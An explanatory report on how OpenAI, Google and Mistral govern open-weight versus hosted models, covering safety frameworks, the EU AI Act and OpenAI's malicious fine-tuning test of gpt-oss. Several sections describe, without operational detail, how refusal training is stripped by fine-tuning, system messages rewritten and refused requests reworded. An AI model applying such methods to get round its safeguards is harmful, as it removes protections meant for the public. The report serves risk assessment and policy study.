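# How AI developers apply different safety rules to their open-weight and closed models

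## What a developer still controls after a release

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The trained weights hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone who has the file containing them can run or change the model.

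Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, though the training data and the code that produced them may stay secret. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a partner runs, and users reach it over the internet through an app such as ChatGPT or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The comparison here covers three companies that do both. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes two models under the name gpt-oss and hosts its GPT series. Google publishes Gemma and hosts Gemini. Mistral, a French company, publishes its main general-purpose models and offers some specialised ones, such as its document reader, only as a paid service.

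Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards, and it needs far less computing than the original run. Among other things, developers use it to train refusals, by giving the model harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The refusal behavior is stored in the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it, but someone with the weights can remove it by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance.

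### One harmful request, followed through each kind of model

Suppose someone wants working code for breaking into a hospital's network and asks a model to write it.

A developer can control access to a hosted model before a user sends a request. Users need an account, and the developer can ask who they are and withhold risky abilities from customers it has not vetted. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model. 吴 (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that business customers in a trusted-access programme got the model first, and that OpenAI put tighter limits on some of the model's advanced cyber abilities.

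A request to a closed model goes to a machine that the developer or its partner controls. A classifier, usually a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, can block the request before the main model sees it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse it. If the model answers, a second classifier can stop the answer before it reaches the user. The developer may also have a record of the exchange, depending on its data terms, and can use it to notice when an account keeps rewording the same question. It can close the account, and it can tighten the classifiers or replace the model for every user at once.

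As a last resort, a developer can switch the model off. ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users after a US export control order of 12 June 2026.

The same person could instead download gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and type the request on their own computer. According to OpenAI's help page for gpt-oss, the company does not receive or process what people send to copies they run themselves. OpenAI therefore cannot see the request, and none of its filters check the request or the model's answer, which leaves refusal training as its only remaining protection.

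If gpt-oss refuses a request, someone running it on their own machine can reword the request as many times as they like without anyone counting the attempts. They also control the system message, which holds standing instructions that gpt-oss ranks above anything a user types, so they can rewrite those instructions or fine-tune the model itself. OpenAI has a web form for reporting content that violates its policies, but it relies on someone submitting a report, and OpenAI can't use a report to change the copy on that person's machine.

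An open-weight model may not even refuse harmful requests. As of October 2025, Mistral described its open models as "not tuned for safety" in its *Model weights* documentation, reasoning that users should test and refine their own moderation.

An open-weight model can also run on the servers of a company that did not make it. OpenAI arranged for many such companies to host its open-weight models before launch, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The hosting company can read requests, block them and close accounts, as OpenAI can with models it hosts itself. So can the deployer, the person or firm that runs the model in a product. Each decides for itself whether to do so, and a person banned by one provider can try another or download the model.

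A company can host other developers' models as well as its own. Mistral's *Models Overview* lists models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek that Mistral serves to its own customers. Mistral also serves its own flagship, Mistral Large 4, whose weights anyone can download. The controls on a request to Large 4 therefore depend on whose machine receives it.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

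Model weights are fairly portable files. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive, and it runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, but copying it takes almost no computing. Apache 2.0, the standard software licence that covers the models, lets people use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. If OpenAI deleted the files from Hugging Face, anyone with a copy could lawfully post them again.

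A downloaded model can also run without any connection to its developer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the product page for Google's current open-weight family, advertises that the smallest versions run completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The developer cannot remotely shut down or repair such a copy. It can publish a corrected version, which careful deployers will probably install, but anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

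OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or to optimise them directly for harm, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or "to revoke access".

Mistral's list of retired models includes Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, two early models with Apache 2.0 licences. Retirement means that Mistral stops serving a model, but it doesn't affect the copies that other people hold.

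A model's size is some obstacle to running it. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly 500 gigabytes at four bits each, so a user would need at least seven 80-gigabyte processors just to hold them. A casual user with a laptop can't do this, but anyone who can rent a server can.

A developer can fix a mistake in a hosted model soon after finding it, but it can't force a fix on everyone who has downloaded published weights. It therefore has to make more of its safety judgements before releasing an open-weight model. OpenAI's timetable for gpt-oss fits that pattern. According to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, chief executive Sam Altman announced the models in March 2025, and the company postponed them indefinitely in July over security concerns. OpenAI released them on 5 August.

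Several developers have a written policy for such decisions, usually called a frontier safety framework, which names the dangerous abilities the developer watches for, sets a capability threshold for each, and commits the developer to extra safeguards for any model that crosses one. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds for severe harm Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, and tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b, as released, stayed below High in all three areas. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI could put some of those safeguards on its servers, but it would have far fewer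 options if it meant to release the model's weights.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers usually publish a document with each important model that describes how they built and tested it. OpenAI calls this document a "system card" for its hosted models but used "model card" for gpt-oss. It explained that the gpt-oss models will be part of many different systems, built and maintained by many different parties.

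ChatGPT combines model weights with filters, account rules and people who investigate abuse, while someone who downloads gpt-oss gets only the weights. OpenAI tells businesses that in some contexts they will have to add their own safeguards to replicate the system-level protections around its API models. A good refusal score in the gpt-oss model card is therefore evidence about the model as OpenAI released it, not about products that others have since built with it.

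Google tests Gemma in a similar way. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the team ran all safety tests without safety filters, which is how a downloader first receives the model. The report also says the team remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage", but it gives no method, and it is hard to see how Google could monitor a copy running offline on a phone. Google can follow public reports of misuse and study the modified versions that people post, but it cannot see the requests users send to an offline copy.

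### What a company gains by giving weights away

When a developer hosts a model, customers reach it through an account and a server, which let the developer both bill for each request and inspect it. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and also sell subscriptions. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million returned, and the cheaper Sol at $2 and $10.

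A developer earns no such fee from weights it gives away. Users of gpt-oss pay whoever sells them the hardware or rents them the server. OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through its own API, so its return on the model has to come from somewhere else.

Part of the demand for open-weight models comes from customers who will not send their data to an outside server, and whom a hosted model therefore serves badly or not at all. Four months before OpenAI's open-weight release, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the plan to conversations with startups and developers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he cited custom fine-tuning, running models on a firm's own premises, and "deployments requiring full data control".

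Adoption is another motive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents open models as a complement to the company's hosted ones and recommends the API to developers who want image or audio input and built-in tools. OpenAI also made gpt-oss compatible with the API its paying customers use, which should make it easier to switch between the open and hosted models.

National rivalry is another motive for releasing open models. OpenAI writes that open models made in the United States help "expand democratic AI rails", and heise interpreted the release mainly as a response to Chinese competitors. OpenAI also gives more public-spirited reasons, such as lowering barriers for emerging markets and small organisations. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible".

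Google says it releases Gemma because it believes openness can spread the benefits of AI across society, and that it must keep weighing this belief against the risk of malicious use. Gemma's product page is more commercial and addresses "enterprises and sovereign organizations". Google also rents out computing, so customers who run Gemma on Google's cloud still pay Google.

Mistral depends on openness more than the other two. When it released its Mistral 3 family in December 2025, Mistral (2025) spoke of empowering developers and of "distributed intelligence". When it announced Large 4, its main theme was sovereign AI, meaning that a government or company runs its models on machines it controls and does not rely on a foreign supplier. Mistral stressed in that announcement that it trained the model in Europe and that customers can host and customise it themselves. It makes money from its own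 API, rented computing, and commercial licences for models whose free licence is restricted. Large 4 has an adapted version of the permissive MIT licence. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Mistral Large 4*, use is free until the user starts selling model hosting, which is Mistral's own business.

These are the companies' own accounts, and some of them are advertising. The sovereignty argument, at least, is based on a real event. In June 2026, a European firm that had built its product on Anthropic's strongest models lost access to them because of a US government order. A buyer worried about losing access this way has a reason to choose published weights, because nobody can recall them.

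### Current models in late 2026

The three companies differ in which models they release openly. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several new hosted models but no new open-weight ones, and gpt-oss was about fifteen months old when GPT-6.2 appeared. Google built Gemma 4 from the research behind Gemini 3 and keeps it small, at 31 billion weights or fewer. Mistral publishes the weights of its largest model, though customers could use Large 4 through the API for about three weeks before it released them. The table leaves out most audio, coding and other specialised models.

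| Developer | Model | Access | Released | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Hosted | 17 November 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 5 August 2025 | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy |
| Google | Gemini family | Hosted | Successive versions | None |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Open-weight | 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Open-weight; Mistral also hosts it | API 6 October 2026, weights 29 October 2026 | Adapted MIT, free unless the user sells model hosting |
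| Mistral | Small 4 | Open-weight; Mistral also hosts it | By June 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 (3B, 8B, 14B) | Open-weight; Mistral also hosts it | 2 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | OCR 4.1 (document reader) | Paid service | By June 2026 | None; Mistral labels it "Premier" |

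## What safety frameworks and EU law say about publishing weights

OpenAI, Google and EU law all set conditions on publishing a model's weights, and the conditions become harder to meet as the model becomes more capable. Neither company has a written rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and EU law doesn't ban it outright. OpenAI and Google wrote their own conditions and can change them. The EU's AI Act binds all three companies whenever they offer a model in Europe, even for free.

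### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area it tracks. A model reaches High when it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical when it would open a new route with no ready precedent.

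| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
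| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice in biology compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model can therefore count as High even if many other recent models would give the same help.

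When a model reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders, and must protect the weights from theft during development. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own before any large-scale use inside the company. At the High level in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only the protection against theft. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it committed to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

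OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

This second version of the framework dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had earlier said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it still used the 2025 definition when it placed Astra at that level in September. The chapters on dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, are still organized by High and Critical.

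### Why a High model would be hard to publish

OpenAI's framework mentions the release of weights in only a few places. It lists release among the changes that can make an existing safety assessment out of date, so a model cleared for OpenAI's API may need a new assessment before OpenAI publishes its weights. OpenAI also commits to testing models with the kind of access an attacker will have, and gives fine-tuning as the example for models whose weights it will release. It did this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for harmful uses. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since other people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

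Suppose the tests put a model at High in biology. OpenAI would then have to identify every plausible route from the model to severe harm and show that at least one of three claims holds for each:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists attempts to trick it.
- **Usage monitoring:** automated systems and human reviewers would catch a malicious user before the harm reached an unacceptable scale.
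- **Trust-based access:** the people who can use the model would not use it for severe harm.

Neither monitoring nor trust-based access can work for a model that anyone may download and run privately. OpenAI does mention releasing weights as a form of trust-based access that it could grant to selected parties. That would cover giving the weights to a vetted laboratory, but not posting them on Hugging Face.

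That leaves robustness, for which OpenAI's examples include refusal training, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, and steering the model's internal activity while it runs. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the steering and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Removing dangerous knowledge looks more promising, but a model without that knowledge would probably not test as High in the first place. OpenAI never states that a High model has to stay on its servers, but it is hard to see how one with public weights could meet OpenAI's own criteria.

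OpenAI may, however, relax its safeguards if another developer has already released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Whether such comparisons are a sound basis for a release is disputed.

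The requirement to protect weights from theft is poorly suited to open models. OpenAI's controls for High models include encryption, strict limits on which employees can access the weights, and round-the-clock monitoring. These controls serve no purpose once OpenAI publishes the weights. The problem is greatest for self-improvement, because theft protection is the only requirement at the High level. OpenAI has no stated rule on whether it could publish the weights of a model rated High in that category.

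OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, also has no specific rule for open weights. It includes measures to protect "unreleased model weights" and a promise to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. Its bar for harm is much lower, at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

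The same document covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release. That is plausible for ChatGPT, but relying on monitoring would leave an open-weight model with almost no protection.

### ChatGPT Agent and gpt-oss

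OpenAI applied its High threshold to two launches less than three weeks apart, one hosted and one open-weight. ChatGPT Agent is a hosted system that can browse the web, run code and work with a user's files. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025, the company treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. On 5 August it released the open-weight gpt-oss models, after finding that the larger one stayed below High.

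These decisions are consistent with the framework. The two products used different models, and OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss accounted for fine-tuning by attackers. But OpenAI could treat ChatGPT Agent as High and still sell it, because it could filter requests and ban accounts. A High result for gpt-oss would probably have stopped the release.

This means a company loses less by being cautious with a hosted model than with an open-weight one. OpenAI has since described treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A company that wrongly applies that policy to a hosted model will needlessly refuse some legitimate users, but applying it to an open-weight model prevents the release altogether. A company that wants to publish weights therefore has a strong reason to want its tests to place the model below High, and the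 whole safety argument depends on that one finding. Outsiders have good reason to examine the tests behind an open release more closely than those behind a hosted one.

### Google's two levels of dangerous capability

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each CCL describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Google sets CCLs for misuse in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It sets others for models that speed up or automate AI research.

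The CBRN level applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant harm that falls short of severe. One TCL covers CBRN, and another covers models that might be able to evade basic oversight. Google has no TCL yet for cyberattacks or manipulation.

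Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to assess how close a model is to each capability level, and gives the model tools and extra computing power so that the results reflect what others could build with it. For each CCL, Google also sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the CCL itself. If a model reaches no tracked or critical level, Google considers its risk acceptable for release and the framework requires no further safeguards. Most of the framework would then not affect whether Google publishes the weights.

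Google recommends that developers protect the weights at Security Level 2+ for every misuse CCL. The number refers to a scale on which RAND, an American research organisation, ranks defences by the kind of attacker they should stop. Google added the plus sign to indicate extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups. These include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team that looks for insider threats, and security staff on call at all hours.

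Google could have recommended a higher level for CBRN, but it reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it from a company with decent defences. This reasoning is sensible for theft but doesn't apply to publication, because people with modest resources can download published weights. Google's explanation for guarding weights is that releasing them may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it.

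### Google's conditions for accepting the risk

When a model reaches a tracked or critical level for misuse, Google will release it only if two conditions hold. One concerns deployment: the safeguards must have brought the remaining risk of harm down to an acceptable level. The other concerns security, and Google can satisfy it in any of three ways:

- It has protected the weights at the recommended level.
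- It judges the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.
- It judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

The last option lets Google use its judgement about whether to publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level. Without it, Google could hardly ever publish them, because weights that anyone can download can't be kept at Security Level 2+.

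As written, the clause is only a way to satisfy the security condition, so the deployment condition still applies. Google waives the deployment condition for internal use and further development, but publishing weights is neither. Under a separate passage, external deployments happen only after the responsible body inside Google has found the remaining risk acceptable. For a model at a critical level, that body must also review a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to release.

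The deployment condition leaves Google room for judgment, however. Google gives no number for acceptable risk and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The factors it lists are how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often related harm has occurred. The benefits of openness are not on that list, but the list is open-ended and Google writes elsewhere that it wants to balance safety with innovation, so someone who favors a release could still argue that the benefits should count.

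Google applies the open-release clause even to models that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers. It recommends Security Level 4 for those models and warns that unrestricted access "could be catastrophic". It is hard to imagine benefits that would outweigh such a catastrophe, and Google gives no example.

### A Gemma model at the CBRN level

Suppose a future Gemma model reaches the CBRN critical level in Google's tests, and Google wants to publish it as usual.

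Google would start with the deployment condition. Its list of possible safeguards includes safety training, monitoring, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse), checking users' identities, and paying outsiders to report flaws. For a hosted Gemini model, Google could use all of them. Before releasing a downloadable Gemma model, it could train the model to refuse harmful requests and could pay people to find weaknesses. After release, it would have no accounts to moderate or users to verify, and it could not force a patch onto copies that people already had.

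The Gemma team would therefore need to show that the safety training holds up on its own. A high refusal rate would not be enough, because Google's process accounts for the chance that someone circumvents or deactivates a safeguard, and a capable attacker who has the weights can try to do that by fine-tuning. The scale of the release would also count against it, since Google treats large public deployments as riskier than small private ones.

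If no other public model had reached the CBRN level, Google would have little to put in its safety case. It should then keep the model on its servers, or work on the safeguards until the evidence improved. Judging that openness greatly benefits medicine or education would satisfy the security condition but not the deployment condition.

Google's framework explicitly allows it to argue that Gemma would add little risk if a rival had already published a model at the same level with weaker safeguards. The rival's release would also help Google meet the security condition. A file that anyone can download has no protection, so Google could match the rival's security without doing anything, and might not need the open-release clause at all. Google rightly warns that some of its safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, but this also means that the least careful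 capable developer has a large influence on what the others may do.

If a Gemma model reached only the lower, tracked level for CBRN, Google would still have to assess the remaining risk, but it would not need a safety case. Google recommends no particular security level for such models.

### When the EU presumes a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Models already on the market before 2 August have until August 2027 to comply.

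The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to firms that build on the model, but providers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Non-European providers of open-source models also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU.

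To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and share the model freely. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss and Gemma 4, meets the licence requirement. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, so Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model whose licence restricts selling model hosting, probably does not qualify as open-source in the EU's sense.

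None of these exemptions apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities or its number of users.

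By a rough estimate, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b falls below the threshold. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, which perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. At full speed, they would have completed about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, and real training runs are well below full speed. However, the Commission also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which could raise the total.

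A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. By that estimate, a Gemma model with 31 billion weights would need about 54 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Google trained the largest model in the previous Gemma generation on 14 trillion. Of the three companies' open models, Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion weights, is the most likely to be over the threshold.

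The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can acquire abilities that would once have required a much bigger training run, and the legal presumption may miss it. The company frameworks have an advantage here because OpenAI and Google test what a model can do and apply their thresholds at any size. However, a company cannot easily dispute whether it has crossed the legal threshold.

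### What the Code of Practice asks of open models

Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights, though the Act's preamble notes that the necessary measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release.

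The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed.

Signatories commit to safeguards robust enough for the way they release the model, and the Code lists fine-tuning attacks among the pressures to consider. This commitment should matter most for open weights, because a provider that lets people download the model cannot meet it by pointing to filters on its own servers. The Code also includes the option of staging access, for instance by holding back the weights at first.

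The Code is more lenient about security. A signatory need not apply the Code's protections against theft to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. For other models, the duty lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a company planning an open release must protect the weights until then. A theft during testing would put the model in circulation before anyone knew what it could do.

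Each strong open release shrinks the set of hosted models that companies must protect under the Code. Comparing a hosted model with an open one may not be simple in practice, because the hosted model can be worse at most tasks but better at the one that matters for making a weapon. A careful provider would compare dangerous abilities separately rather than rely on a general benchmark.

Like Google's framework, the Code relaxes the rules on guarding weights when openness makes guarding them pointless, but still separately requires developers to reduce the risk from the release itself. Neither sets a numerical limit on that risk for all developers. Signatories to the Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

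They also send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model and keep it current. OpenAI lists further training that materially changes a model's capabilities as one reason to update such a report. With an open-weight model, someone else may do this training, and the developer may learn of it late or never. That person seldom takes on the developer's legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

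### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, which it could not do for the first year. It may demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including through an API or by inspecting source code. It can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to hand over information or give access.

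Open weights make evaluation easier because the Commission's experts can download the model and study it without the company's help. The power of recall is much less effective, since the company could take down the official files but not the copies people already had.

The threat of a fine can still influence a developer's decision before it publishes a model's weights. A developer that releases a systemic-risk model after poor testing could later be fined for that failure, even though no order could bring the weights back.

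## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's safety case for gpt-oss depended on showing that the model was below the High threshold and would stay there even if outsiders modified it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to help with biological threats and another to break into computers, measured what each could do, and kept both private. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), written by OpenAI employees about their company's own model, outlines the method and reports the results.

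### Why refusal scores say little about an open-weight model

Developers have often judged the safety of an open-weight model by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Wallace and colleagues cite early reports on Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Since fine-tuning can remove refusals, the developer also needs to know what the model could do without them or after further training.

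One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about creating biological threats, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so its score did not measure its ability to answer them. The maliciously fine-tuned version scored above the experts.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The test assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Downloading gpt-oss gives this attacker a better model than they could build from scratch.

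The attacker's seven-figure budget is large compared with the cost of gpt-oss itself. The larger model's training run took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at a roughly assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A real developer also pays for staff and failed experiments, but the main thing this attacker lacks is probably expertise.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker would, using its own tools, including the training software it uses for its reasoning models. Few criminals have comparable tools, so if OpenAI could not push the model to High, a weaker team using similar methods would probably fail too.

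Some plausible actors differ from the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes its own version. The start-up might have more resources than that attacker and no bad intentions. Someone who wanted to cause harm could then start with the start-up's model.

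More people may also become able to carry out this kind of attack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biology models, which are specialised models trained on data such as DNA sequences. If the same help works for general models like gpt-oss, attackers will need less skill of their own. More people could then reach the worst case OpenAI measured, but that worst case would not become more severe, since OpenAI already assumed a skilled attacker.

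### Removing the refusals

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards some of them, making similar answers more likely. In the first stage, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability, as measured by benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

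The result is a helpful-only model, one that answers every request. OpenAI had already made such versions of its hosted models, including ChatGPT Agent, because refusals interfere with measuring ability. Outsiders never get access to those versions, but they can make their own helpful-only version of gpt-oss.

This part of the result was unsurprising, because earlier researchers had removed refusals from many open models and people had already posted "uncensored" versions of several. Refusal training is therefore useful mainly when people use the model unmodified.

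In the second stage, OpenAI tried to raise the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High capability in that area and had already been trained extensively on software tasks. OpenAI still tested the released and helpful-only versions on self-improvement, and found that its hosted models o3 and o4-mini did best overall.

### What the biology training achieved

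For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web and gave it a mix of public and internal material, some of it from experts. Early experiments showed that the model was weakest, compared with human experts, at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added exercises in that skill. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have.

OpenAI compared the result with o3, a hosted reasoning model it had already placed below High. It used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what someone might get from a hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. It also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and used scores from human experts where it had them.

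The two sets of results come from different versions of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint, a copy saved shortly before training ended, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the released version. In the table, the comparisons with o3 and the comparisons with experts on long written answers come from Wallace and colleagues' paper. The other comparisons with experts come from the model card.

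| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose answers that usually take hands-on experience or contacts in the field | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two | One point above |
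| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% on a higher measure | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in procedures that are not available online | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Below |

"Strong individual" means the 80th percentile, a score that about a fifth of the experts beat. The one-point lead over o3 does not appear in the model card, where o3 has the highest score on tacit knowledge too. One point is well within the noise of these tests, so the discrepancy doesn't matter much.

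The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where even the version without malicious fine-tuning scored significantly higher than the other open models. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models, and they could score higher if it had.

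SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI, covering work with pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology problems, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The model card describes a wider SecureBio assessment, which included longer tasks and attempts by people to draw out dangerous help. In that assessment, the tuned model generally beat DeepSeek but stayed below o3 "in overall reliability and depth".

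OpenAI also tried running the model many times on each multiple-choice question and taking the most popular answer. This did not improve the scores.

Wallace and colleagues report that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The specialist training seems to have added less, so wealthy attackers would gain little by paying for it. Poorer attackers could probably get much of the same benefit by removing the refusals and connecting the model to a search tool.

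OpenAI had placed o3 below High, but METR describes o3 as close to that threshold. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology by the time it published gpt-oss. A model about level with o3 on SecureBio's written tests was therefore not far from the level at which OpenAI would have needed much stronger safeguards.

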